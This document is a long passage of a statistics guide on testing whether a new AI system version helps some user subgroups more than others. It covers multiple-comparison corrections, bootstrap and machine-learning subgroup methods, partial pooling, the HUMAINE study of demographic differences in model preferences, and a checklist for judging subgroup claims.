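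| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Results kept** | 5 uncorrected | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of ten tests is 0.005. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, 10 × 0.005 = 5%, however the tests are related. Only the p-value of 0.001 meets the threshold.

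*Holm's procedure* uses the same threshold as Bonferroni, 0.05/10, for the smallest p-value. If that result is significant, nine hypotheses remain, so the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 for the third, and so on until a p-value fails. Here the procedure stops at the second step, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.008, is above 0.05/9 (about 0.0056). If it had been 0.0055, Holm's procedure would have kept two results and Bonferroni one. Holm's procedure also limits the family-wise error rate to 5% and never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

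The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and declares that result positive, along with all those with smaller p-values. Here that is the fourth p-value, 0.02, which equals its threshold, so four results are declared positive.

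A false discovery rate of 5% means that if the developer used this procedure in many experiments, false positives would make up at most 5% of the results kept, on average. It does not mean that each of the four results has a 95% chance of being true. This 5% limit holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones.

Controlling the false discovery rate also makes doubtful findings easier to keep when the family includes tests of differences already known to exist. If the developer added 15 tests of well-known differences, each with a tiny p-value, the family would have 25 tests. The p-value of 0.04 would then rank 20th, with a threshold of 0.05 × 20/25 = 0.04, so the procedure would keep it too.

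Xi and colleagues recommend controlling the family-wise error rate for confirmatory claims, and say the false discovery rate is often more appropriate for exploration. A developer deciding whether to withhold the new version from some users should therefore use Holm's procedure. A developer choosing ten groups to interview can use Benjamini–Hochberg, since an unnecessary interview does little harm.

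A plan can also divide the 5% between tests. For example, the developer might give 2% to an omnibus test of all ten characteristics and 3% to the ten separate tests, using Holm's procedure for those ten. The family-wise error rate is then at most 2% + 3% = 5%. The omnibus test can pick up many small differences that no separate test would detect, while the separate tests can identify one large difference.

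### What the correction costs

An experiment with 80% power to detect the overall gain has only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the p-value threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.0025, so an estimate has to be 3.02 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant. The true interaction is 1.4 standard errors from zero, so power falls from 29% to about 5%, and the experiment will miss nearly all such differences.

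Including more users can make up for the power lost to the correction. The next table gives the number of users needed for 80% power to detect the 4-point difference between native and non-native speakers, with groups of equal size.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each p-value | Users for 80% power | Multiple of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 18,400 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 31,300 | 1.7 |
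| 20 | 0.0025 | 35,100 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 43,900 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 56,400 | 3.1 |

Going from one test to ten raises the required sample by about 13,000 users, as does going from 100 to 1,000. A product with millions of users can supply that many more. Small subgroups are the more serious problem, because long lists tend to include them and the correction further reduces the already low power of their tests.

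### Subgroups that overlap

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when subgroups share many users. "Programmers" and "programmers under 40" will usually have similar estimates, so testing both adds less to the risk of a false positive than testing two unrelated groups. *Maximum-statistic methods* account for this overlap. They estimate how far from zero the most extreme of all the test statistics would fall by chance if the gain were the same in every subgroup, and compare each subgroup's statistic with that value.

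Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026), in *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, designed such a method for trials with hundreds or thousands of overlapping subgroups. It starts by giving every person a *pseudo-outcome*, a number whose average over any subgroup estimates that subgroup's gain. If half the users get each version, the formula is:

pseudo-outcome = predicted gain ± 2 × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

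The sign is plus for users of the new version and minus for users of the old one. The predictions come from a model of how success depends on users' characteristics, fitted to other users. Suppose the model predicts that people like a certain user succeed 60% of the time with the old version and 65% with the new one. In percentage points, the user's pseudo-outcome is one of four numbers:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
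|---|---|---|
| Got the new version | 5 + 2 × (100 − 65) = 75 | 5 + 2 × (0 − 65) = −125 |
| Got the old version | 5 − 2 × (100 − 60) = −75 | 5 − 2 × (0 − 60) = 125 |

The average of these estimates is right even if the model is wrong, though none of them is a sensible estimate for one person. Suppose the true success rates are 60% for the old version and 70% for the new one. Users of the new version average 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 125 = 15 points, and users of the old version average −0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 125 = 5. The average over both arms is 10 points, which is the true gain. A poor model makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them, provided the developer assigned the versions at random.

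The rest of the method has four steps:

1. For each subgroup, subtract the overall average pseudo-outcome from the subgroup's average and divide by the standard error of this difference.
2. Toss a coin for every user. On tails, move the user's pseudo-outcome to the other side of the overall average, at the same distance from it.
3. Recalculate the statistic for every subgroup and record the most extreme one. Repeat the tosses hundreds of times.
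4. The p-value for a subgroup is the share of repetitions whose most extreme statistic is at least as far from zero as the subgroup's original one, with the original data counted as one extra repetition.

This is a *wild bootstrap*. The coin tosses remove any real link between a user's characteristics and gain. Each user gets one toss, which applies in every subgroup the user belongs to, so the simulated statistics overlap in the same way as the real ones. The p-values need no further correction.

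Bornkamp and colleagues illustrate the method with synthetic data that imitate a heart-disease trial, with 2,194 patients on a drug and 3,297 on placebo. Overall, the drug cut a marker of inflammation by about 59% compared with placebo. They divided the patients by 19 characteristics, alone and in pairs, and kept the 1,408 subgroups with at least 50 patients in each arm. The five most extreme subgroups all contained patients with a body mass index above 32, in whom the marker fell by about 65%. That group alone was 5.41 standard errors from the overall effect.

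The top-ranked subgroup was patients with a high body mass index and no gout, at 5.52 standard errors. This subgroup contains 1,715 of the 1,904 patients with a high body mass index, so its estimate comes from nearly the same people as the estimate for all patients with a high body mass index. Its top rank therefore does not show that gout matters. Maximum-statistic methods correct for the number of subgroups, but they do not identify which characteristic is responsible for the result.

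Bornkamp and colleagues simulated trials that each had 500 patients and more than 3,000 subgroups. When the treatment effect was the same for everyone, the wild bootstrap's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Bonferroni p-values were too large, and many were exactly 1. When effects did differ, the wild bootstrap detected the difference more often than Bonferroni did. All the methods did better when they required at least 60 patients per arm in each subgroup, which left only about 200 subgroups. Dropping tiny subgroups before the analysis is therefore a simple way to gain power. These simulations used continuous outcomes, so a developer who measures task completion should first check the method on simulated yes-or-no data.

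### Confirming a gain within overlapping subgroups

A developer may want to list the subgroups in which the new version is better than the old one, whether or not the gains differ between subgroups. *ATHOS* (Wang, 2026) presents a maximum-statistic method for doing this. As in Holm's procedure, the analyst tests the strongest result first and removes each confirmed subgroup before testing the next.

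Wang's main example is a trial of HIV drugs with 221 overlapping subgroups. With Holm's procedure, the strongest result has to be at least 3.69 standard errors from zero to be significant. Allowing for the overlap lowers this to 3.48, the threshold for about 100 independent tests. The developer can calculate this effective number of tests from the users' characteristics before seeing any outcomes.

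There are two usual ways to find the threshold, and each can fail. The first, shuffling the version labels, is exact if the new version changes nobody's outcome. But a subgroup's average gain can also be zero because the version helps some members and harms others. When that happens and the arms are unequal in size, shuffling can make the subgroups look more alike than they are and set the threshold too low. In a family of 50 subgroups that Wang constructed, with three times as many people on the new treatment as on the old, the error rate was 6.4% instead of the intended 2.5%.

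The alternative is a bootstrap that gives each person's outcome a random weight. It allows for gains that cancel out, but works only in large samples. With 200 patients and about 1,500 subgroups, it produced at least one false positive in 40% of simulated trials in which the treatment did nothing.

ATHOS confirms a subgroup only if both methods do. Its false-claim rate was 2.6% in the same simulated trials and 2.3% over 42,000 simulated trials with no treatment effect. The rate can still exceed its target when gains cancel out and subgroups are small. It was 4.1% with a yes-or-no outcome and about 23 patients per subgroup in the smaller arm.

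Luschei and Brannath (2025), in *Family-wise error rate control in clinical trials with overlapping populations*, show that a standard formula can allow far too many false positives when gains and harms cancel out. In their example, a treatment helps a sixth of patients by 4 units, harms two thirds by 1 unit and does nothing for the rest, so the average effect is zero. The share of each kind of patient varies from sample to sample, and a sample with slightly too many of those who benefit shows an overall benefit. The formula ignores this variation, so its error rate was 18% to 19% instead of 2.5%. The effects in the example are unrealistically large, up to eight times the standard deviation of outcomes within a group, so the error rate would rise much less in a realistic comparison of AI versions.

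In Wang's simulations, the extra safety of ATHOS reduced its power only slightly. One set of simulated trials had 2,000 patients, and the treatment raised the success rate by 25 percentage points in a subgroup containing a fifth of them. ATHOS confirmed that subgroup 86% of the time, compared with 81% or 84% for Holm's procedure, depending on how the p-values were calculated. The advantage was larger when 50 subgroups overlapped heavily, with rates of 50% for ATHOS and 27% or 33% for Holm's procedure.

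In the HIV trial, ATHOS confirmed a benefit from one drug combination in 188 subgroups, compared with 179 for Holm's procedure. For a weaker combination, the numbers were 73 and 62. When there is little evidence, ATHOS may confirm no subgroups. In a trial of a workshop for job seekers, 26 of 129 subgroups had p-values below the uncorrected threshold, but neither ATHOS nor Holm's procedure confirmed any.

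A confirmed subgroup does not necessarily gain more than an unconfirmed one. With the weaker HIV combination, ATHOS confirmed a benefit for patients under 40 (41 more immune cells per cubic millimetre, with a standard error of 8) but not for older patients (22 more, with a standard error of 12). A test of the difference between the two groups gives p = 0.17. With the stronger combination, older patients gained more than younger ones, 105 cells against 58. That difference of 47 has a standard error of about 17 and a p-value of about 0.007. But age was one of eleven characteristics tested, and Holm's first threshold is 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. Wang found no interaction in the trial that survived this correction.

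### Letting an algorithm find the subgroups

All these corrections require the developer to fix the list of subgroups without looking at the outcomes. Machine-learning methods instead search many characteristics and their combinations for the groups that gain most.

A *causal forest* estimates the gain for users with any given set of characteristics by averaging the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly divides users into smaller groups, choosing the characteristic and cutpoint that best separate large gains from small ones. The simulations of "optimal" cutpoints showed that searching for the best cutpoint produces many false interactions, and a forest repeats that search thousands of times. Causal forests therefore use *honest* trees, which use some users' data to choose the splits and other users' data to estimate the gains.

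Searching a causal forest's output for subgroups can produce false ones even when the forest uses honest trees. In *Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials*, Rigdon, Baiocchi and Basu (2018) simulated trials in which no characteristic affected the benefit. They ran a causal forest, then fitted a single decision tree to its predictions to get readable subgroups. This produced 5 false subgroups in a trial of 200 patients and 24 in a trial of 6,000. Logistic regression with automatic selection of interactions produced 448 in the larger trial. Rigdon and colleagues simulated only one trial of each kind, so these counts are not error rates. The false subgroups arise because the forest's predictions always vary a little with users' characteristics, and a tree fitted to those predictions splits on that variation even when it is noise.

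The generic machine-learning method of Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues uses separate data to check the predictions. It works with any algorithm, including a causal forest:

1. Split the users into two halves at random.
2. In one half, train the algorithm to predict each user's gain.
3. Apply the predictions to the other half and sort those users into, say, five groups, from the smallest predicted gain to the largest.
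4. Estimate the actual gain in each group by comparing the two arms, and test whether larger predicted gains go with larger actual gains.
5. Compare the characteristics of the top and bottom groups, such as their age or language.
6. Repeat with many random splits. Report the median estimates, and double the median p-value to allow for the repeated splitting.

The test is valid even if the predictions are inaccurate. If the algorithm has learned only noise, the five groups will have similar gains in the second half, and the test will rarely be significant. The method can show that gains differ along the predicted ranking and which users are at each end, but not which characteristic causes the difference.

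### Why discovery and confirmation need separate data

Suppose a new version adds 4 points for everyone, and a developer estimates the gain in 20 separate subgroups with 1,000 users per arm in each. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The largest of 20 such estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, so the best subgroup will appear to gain about 8 points and the worst about 0. An ordinary interaction test between these two subgroups typically gives p of about 0.008, because it does not account for the developer having picked them for their extreme results. In a new experiment, both subgroups would on average gain 4 points.

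Using new data removes this bias because the luck that made a subgroup stand out does not carry over. The new data must come from different users, because a user who succeeded by being unusually skilled will keep succeeding in later sessions.

However, splitting a single experiment in two lowers the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose an experiment has 18,400 users and 20 characteristics, one of which has a true 4-point difference in gain between two equal groups. Testing all 20 on the full data with a Bonferroni correction has about 41% power to detect it. If the developer instead uses half the users to find the strongest interaction and the other half to confirm it, they pick the right characteristic only about 44% of the time. The confirming test then has 51% power, so the overall chance of success is about 22%. Wang found the same in simulations, where designs that split the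 trial confirmed the true subgroup at most 55% of the time, compared with 86% for ATHOS.

A developer with a fixed list of subgroups should test them on all the data and correct for the number of subgroups. Splitting the data is for searches too flexible for the subgroups to be listed in advance. Xi and colleagues describe a trial design that uses such a split, the *adaptive signature design*. Researchers fix the whole search procedure in the trial plan. They then use one part of the trial to define the patients who should benefit, and the rest to test whether they do.

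Medical researchers may wait years for another trial, but an AI developer can often search freely for subgroup differences in one experiment and run a second one on new users the following month. The second experiment needs to test only one or two interactions, and the developer can make it large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters.

### Whether exploratory analyses need correction

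Statisticians agree that a planned claim needs protection from false positives. They disagree about what to do when researchers are only looking for ideas.

One argument against correction is that also looking at age doesn't change the evidence about native speakers. Correction also makes real differences easier to miss, which matters more when the next step is only another experiment. Bornkamp and colleagues recount that the researchers who proposed plotting the effect in every subgroup left out p-values and confidence intervals because they feared these would distract from medically important subgroups. They wanted the research team to discuss the plot instead.

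People see patterns in noise. Among 1,408 subgroups with identical true effects, about 70 would have uncorrected p-values below 0.05, and small subgroups would have the most extreme estimates. Bornkamp and colleagues therefore add corrected p-values to the plot, but to measure surprise rather than to make decisions. They convert each p-value to the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 4.3 heads and 0.001 to about 10.

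Burke, Sussman and colleagues (2015) argue in *Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses* that most of the subgroup differences researchers test for probably do not exist, a more basic problem that correction does not solve. Of roughly 1,200 subgroup analyses in leading journals, 7% were positive, barely more than the 5% that chance alone would produce. They suggest about 5% as a generous starting guess for the probability that an average published subgroup analysis concerns a real difference.

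With that starting point, the calculation for an interaction as large as the overall gain is:

- Without correction, 29% power and a 5% false positive rate give a true positive in 0.05 × 0.29 = 1.4% of tests and a false one in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.8%. About 23% of the significant results are real.
- With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the figures are 0.05 × 0.052 = 0.26% and 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.24%. About 52% of the significant results are real, but the tests miss 95% of the real differences.

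Correction more than doubles the share of positive results that are real, but only to about half. Testing hypotheses that are more likely to be true helps more. If half the tested differences were real, 85% of positive results would be real even without correction. Burke and colleagues recommend no more than one or two main subgroup analyses per trial, each with at least a 20% chance, and preferably more than 50%, of concerning a real difference. They recommend that researchers report all other subgroup analyses separately as exploratory, and that doctors ignore those results until another study confirms them.

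They don't oppose exploration outright, because the BARI heart trial produced a finding about patients with diabetes that they say there was little reason to expect. But other studies had given the BARI investigators a reason to expect it, so the case supports following up outside evidence partway through a trial more than it supports testing every subgroup.

An AI developer can avoid much of the dispute over correction by reporting the number of tests, every estimate with its interval, and both corrected and uncorrected p-values, so that readers can apply their own standard. But the developer should not use correction to dismiss possible harm. If retired people appear to lose 4 points and the result is no longer significant after correction for 20 tests, the developer still has a reason to run a larger experiment with retired users.

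### How often subgroup claims hold up

*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known check on subgroup claims in medicine. It collected 64 randomised trials whose abstracts claimed that a treatment worked differently in different subgroups, and compared those claims with later research.

| | Number of claims |
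|---|---|
| Claims in abstracts | 117 |
| With a significant interaction test | 46 |
| Of those 46, planned in advance | 13 |
| Of those 46, corrected for multiple tests | 1 |
| Of those 46, tested again by a later trial or meta-analysis | 5 |
| Confirmed by the later research | 0 |

Over 60% of the claims lacked support from their own data. The last two rows are more striking but weaker evidence. With no successes in five attempts, the true rate of confirmation could still be as high as about 45%. The attempts may also have been too small to detect real differences. If all five differences were real and each attempt had 29% power, all five would fail about 18% of the time. It may be more worrying that researchers never retested 41 of the 46 findings.

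Later studies of particular characteristics found similar results. In *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews*, Liu, Ioannidis and colleagues (2019) examined 928 reviews that combine the results of medical trials. Of 65 analyses that tested whether a treatment's effect differed between separate age groups, 7 (11%) reported a significant interaction. They also cite an earlier study in which 7% of 109 analyses of differences between men and women were significant. These rates are only slightly above the 5% expected by chance, although low power would keep them low even if many of the differences were real.

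Machine learning has not yet helped much. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that used many characteristics at once to predict who benefits from a treatment. Researchers modeled the treatment effect directly in 41 analyses, using causal forests in 13 of them. They typically tried 17 characteristics and claimed to find differences in 31 of the 41, but Selby and colleagues judged only 32% of the claims from such models credible. Researchers tested their predictions on outside data in only 10 of the 41 analyses. Good performance on that test usually made a model more credible.

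The reviewers judged 87% of the claimed differences credible when researchers used a simpler approach, which groups patients by their predicted risk of a bad outcome and compares the treatment's effect across those groups. This approach uses only one characteristic, the risk score, and there is a strong reason to expect a difference, since patients at higher risk have more to gain. For an AI system, the equivalent is to group users by their predicted chance of failing with the old version. But 13 of the 23 differences that researchers claimed with this approach appeared only when the effect was measured in percentage points, not as a ratio.

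## Estimating every subgroup's gain by partial pooling

The tests so far check whether the gain differs between subgroups. A developer who expects small differences between almost all subgroups may prefer to estimate how much each one gains. When each subgroup's gain is estimated separately, the most extreme estimates are usually too extreme, as when the best of 20 identical subgroups appeared to gain 8 points although its true gain was 4. *Partial pooling* corrects for this by moving each subgroup's estimate towards the overall gain, and moving it further when the subgroup has less data.

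### How far each estimate moves

The method assumes that the subgroups' true gains vary around the overall gain with a standard deviation called tau (τ). The experiment then measures each true gain with a standard error, s. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a subgroup is:

pooled estimate = overall gain + w × (subgroup's own estimate − overall gain), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

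Suppose the overall gain is 4 points, tau is 2 points, and one subgroup has an estimated gain of 10 points with a standard error of 3. The weight w is 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31, so the pooled estimate is about 5.8 points. The 6-point gap between the subgroup's original estimate and the overall gain is partly a real difference and partly sampling error. Sampling error typically shifts an estimate by 3 points, while a subgroup's true gain typically differs from the overall gain by 2, so the formula removes most of the gap.

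With the same tau and the same estimate of 10 points, the result depends on how many users the subgroup has:

| Users per arm | Standard error (points) | Weight | Pooled estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 1 | 0.80 | 8.8 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| 530 | 3 | 0.31 | 5.8 |
| 130 | 6 | 0.10 | 4.6 |

Pooling also makes the estimates more precise. For the subgroup with a standard error of 3, the typical error falls to 3 × √0.31, or about 1.7 points. The 95% interval changes from 4.1–15.9 to 2.6–9.1.

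In the enalapril trial, Henderson and colleagues applied this model to 12 subgroups formed by age, sex and heart function. Three of the 12 separate estimates suggested that the drug did harm. After pooling, all 12 estimates showed a benefit, the smallest being a reduction of about 11% in the rate of death or hospital admission, compared with 26% overall. The estimates for women changed most because the trial had far fewer women than men.

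### Why the prior on tau matters

The analyst has to estimate tau from how much the subgroups' results vary. In the example with four occupations, the gains were 7, 5, 2 and −4 points. Their variance is 23, of which sampling error explains about 4.8. The remaining 18.2 is an estimate of tau squared, so the estimate of tau is about 4.3 points. With only four groups, this estimate is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for tau runs from about 1.6 to 18 points.

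A Bayesian analysis therefore also needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values of tau are plausible before anyone sees the results. Henderson and colleagues use a *half-normal* prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Its scale sets how large tau is likely to be. The choice of scale changes the conclusion about retired people, whose own estimate is −4 points:

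| Scale of the prior (points) | Prior median of tau (points) | Retired people's pooled gain (points) | Probability that they are worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.3 | −1.1 | 69% |
| 10 | 6.7 | −2.7 | 88% |

A developer who chose the first prior after seeing the results could hide the harm. The plan should specify the prior, and the analyst should report how the results change under other priors. Past releases are a good basis for the prior if the developer knows how much their gains varied by occupation.

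The choice of prior matters less as the number of subgroups grows. Henderson and colleagues analyzed 12 subgroups in the enalapril trial, and their results barely changed when they varied the prior's parameter from 0.1 to 100. With two subgroups, tau has to be estimated from a single difference, so the ordinary interaction estimate with its interval is easier to defend.

### The argument that pooling replaces correction

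Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that an analyst who uses partial pooling usually doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. The usual corrections guard against finding a difference where there is exactly none, but Gelman and his colleagues doubt that any two groups respond in exactly the same way. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or exaggerating its size. A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals without changing the estimates, while partial pooling reduces exaggeration by pulling the estimates toward each other.

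Pooling also makes comparisons between subgroups more cautious. It multiplies the difference between two equally precise estimates by w, but the standard error of that difference only by √w, so the ratio of the difference to its standard error is multiplied by √w. With a tau of 2 and standard errors of 3, the original difference has to be 3.5 times its standard error, instead of 1.96 times, for the pooled comparison to look significant. This is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests. With a tau of 10, the threshold is only 2.05. The strength of the correction depends on how much the subgroups really vary, not on how many comparisons the analyst makes.

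Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools. The separate estimates ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. The pooled estimates ranged only from 5 to 11. They then simulated 1,000 such studies in which the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools:

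| | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Of those, share with the right direction | 63% | 89% |
| Studies with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |

However, pooling finds fewer real differences. When the true effects varied twice as much, 12% of the separate comparisons were significant, and 86% of those had the right direction. With pooling, 3% were significant, and 96% of those had the right direction.

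### What pooling does not guarantee

The protection depends on the prior and the model of the data both being correct, a condition stated in a later post on Gelman's blog, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016). The model also has to include all the comparisons, because pooling cannot allow for subgroups that an analyst examined and left out. Gelman (2017) advises against picking two or three comparisons out of context.

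*Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (Ogle, Peltier and colleagues, 2019) tested the argument on 201,600 simulated datasets. Each had 5, 10 or 20 groups, and some pairs of groups were exactly equal. Pooling never gave a higher family-wise error rate than separate estimates, but its rate still exceeded 5% in about 73% of the 2,016 scenarios. The rate was higher when group sizes were unequal.

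The 73% probably overstates the danger for an experiment on AI versions. In two thirds of the scenarios, the groups differed from each other at least as much as individuals within a group did. For task completion, that would mean a tau of about 49 points, at which the model hardly pools at all. Ogle and colleagues found that the error rate fell to 5% once pooling was strong enough, roughly when the estimates move 50% to 65% of the way to the overall gain. In the occupation example, they move only about 20% of the way when tau is 4.3, so pooling would give little protection there.

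Pooling can hide a real effect in a small group, which is the more serious risk for a developer looking for harm. Suppose a new version breaks compatibility with screen readers, and blind users' success rate falls by 10 points while the overall gain is 4. With 130 blind users per arm, the estimate from their data alone has a standard error of 6 points. If that estimate is exactly −10 and tau is 2, the pooled estimate is 4 − 0.1 × 14, or a gain of 2.6 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 6.3. The interval excludes the true change of −10 because the model assigns almost no probability to a group being 14 points below the average.

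Pooling reduces the average error across all subgroups, but the error for any one of them can still be large. It also assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular subgroup to differ. If the developer knows that the new version changed how pages work with screen readers, the model can draw blind users' estimate towards a separate prediction for people who use screen readers. In either case, the developer should publish each subgroup's unpooled estimate next to the pooled one.

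### HUMAINE: 28 models and 22 groups of people

The largest published use of partial pooling to compare how groups judge AI systems is HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected votes on 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They recruited participants from 22 strata: six combinations of age and country, eight ethnic groups and eight political groups.

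Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style.

The statistical model gives every AI model a skill, plus small adjustments for each age, ethnic and political group. For a given participant, model A's advantage over model B is:

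advantage = (A's skill − B's skill) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) / √3

Excluding ties, the odds that A wins are e raised to twice the advantage. The adjustments for age share one tau, those for ethnicity another and those for politics a third. If age groups hardly differ, their adjustments therefore shrink towards zero. The prior for each tau has a mean of 1/12, or about 0.08. An adjustment of that size in favour of one of two equally skilled models would change the split of votes from 50–50 to about 52–48. Small differences are therefore more likely under the prior, but larger ones are possible.

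Petrova and colleagues average the absolute difference between each model's rank in a group and its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places by age, 1.3 by ethnicity and 1.5 by politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. They conclude that age is the main source of disagreement and that a single leaderboard does not show it.

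### Why ranks move when groups agree

An average rank shift can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive. We therefore need to estimate how large it would be if every group had the same preferences.

A rough calculation shows that chance alone could cause a large shift in the rankings. The paper reports 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per stratum. Each involves two of the 28 models, so a typical model appears in about 160, and its share of wins in one stratum has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true shares were spread evenly from 35% to 65%, neighbours would be about 1.1 points apart. An analyst who ranked the models separately in each stratum would then see an average shift of about two and a half places, even with no real disagreement between strata. If the shares ran from 20% to 80%, the shift would be about one and a half places.

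HUMAINE's partial pooling should make the chance shift smaller than this, but nobody can tell how much smaller from the published results. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the estimated values of tau, or the shift to expect if all groups agreed. The released dataset of votes would allow someone to calculate a baseline:

1. Fit the model without any demographic adjustments.
2. Keep every participant and the pair of models they saw, but let the fitted model generate new votes.
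3. Fit the full model to these votes and calculate the average rank shifts.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and compare the results with 2.8, 1.3 and 1.5.

Even without a baseline, there is some evidence that the age result is real. There are fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so they tend to be larger and noise should move their ranks less, yet their ranks moved about twice as far. This is not conclusive, because a chance pattern by age would also raise the estimated tau for age and weaken the pooling. The shifts by ethnicity and politics are much weaker evidence of real differences. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), an earlier report on 27 models, described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political ones, the reverse of the order in the paper.

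The share of ties gives clearer evidence that age matters in some way. It rose from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those over 55, a difference that would be more than three standard errors from zero even with only 3,000 independent votes in each band. Older people chose a winner less often, but this doesn't show that they prefer different models.

An appendix on ties has the same problem as the rank shifts. Petrova and colleagues split the variation in tie rates into the separate effects of two characteristics and their interaction. For age and ethnicity in the United States, the interaction accounted for 41% of the variation, a share they call substantial. But a table of three age bands and four ethnic groups has 11 independent differences, and 6 of them belong to the interaction. If every cell contained only noise, in equal amounts, the interaction would account for about 6/11,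 or 55%, of the variation on average.

### Who saw which models, and on what topics

Each stratum had its own tournament, in which an algorithm chose pairs of AI models whose outcome was hard to predict. Groups therefore saw different pairs, so their raw win rates are not comparable. The statistical model adjusts for opponents' strength. Choosing pairs based on earlier results does not bias this analysis as long as the statistical model describes the votes correctly. But if an AI model does unusually well against certain rivals, a single skill score cannot describe it, and a group that saw more of those rivals may appear to like it more.

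The participants also chose their own topics, so a difference between age groups may reflect what each group asked about rather than what it values in an answer. Different tasks could likewise explain the different gains of native and non-native speakers.

### Ranks as a measure of interaction

How many places a model moves in a ranking depends on how close together the models are. If neighbouring models are 1.1 points apart, a shift of 2.8 places is a change of only about 3 points in the share of wins. If another 28 models joined in the same range, the same 3-point change would move a model nearly six places, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

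Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, finds that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. According to the report, small differences in how a group votes can still move a model several places, because models in the middle of the table are nearly tied. The leaderboard now sorts models into statistical tiers to discourage people from reading too much into a rank.

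One advantage of ranks is that no change of scale can remove a true reversal, such as young people preferring model A to model B while older people prefer B to A. Showing that such a reversal exists requires testing those two models against each other in both groups, which an average over 28 models does not do.

HUMAINE compares many models from many companies. It does not test whether a new version improves on its predecessor more for some users than for others, but its method could do so where both versions are on the list, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 were. The test would compare how often each age group chooses Grok 4 over Grok 3. But 28 models make 378 possible pairs, and about 24,000 votes leave an average of only 63 per pair, so most of the evidence would have to come from votes between each version and the other models they both faced. A developer could instead show the two versions to 2,000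 people, half of them young and half old. If everyone picked a winner, the difference between the age groups would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

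## Judging a published claim: trials that assigned people to different models

HUMAINE asked people which of two models they preferred. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to different models and measured how well they worked with them, which comes closer to showing who gains from a new version. Some report that less skilled people gain most. Wallach and colleagues checked subgroup claims in medical abstracts and found that most lacked support from the studies' own data, so readers need a way to judge such claims.

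### Five questions about a claimed difference

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) present a checklist called ICEMAN in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. They gathered 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, chose among them with a panel of experts, and had 17 potential users try drafts on published claims. The version for randomised trials has five questions, each with four possible answers. The table shows the worst and best answer to each question.

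| Question | Worst answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | They found the difference afterwards, or predicted the opposite | An earlier protocol states the right direction |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Earlier evidence points the other way | A closely related trial found the same interaction |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p above 0.05 | p of 0.005 or less |
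| Did they test few characteristics, or correct for the number? | More than about 10, with no correction | Three or fewer, according to a protocol, or a correction |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cutpoints? | They searched for the best cutpoint | They used the full range of values |

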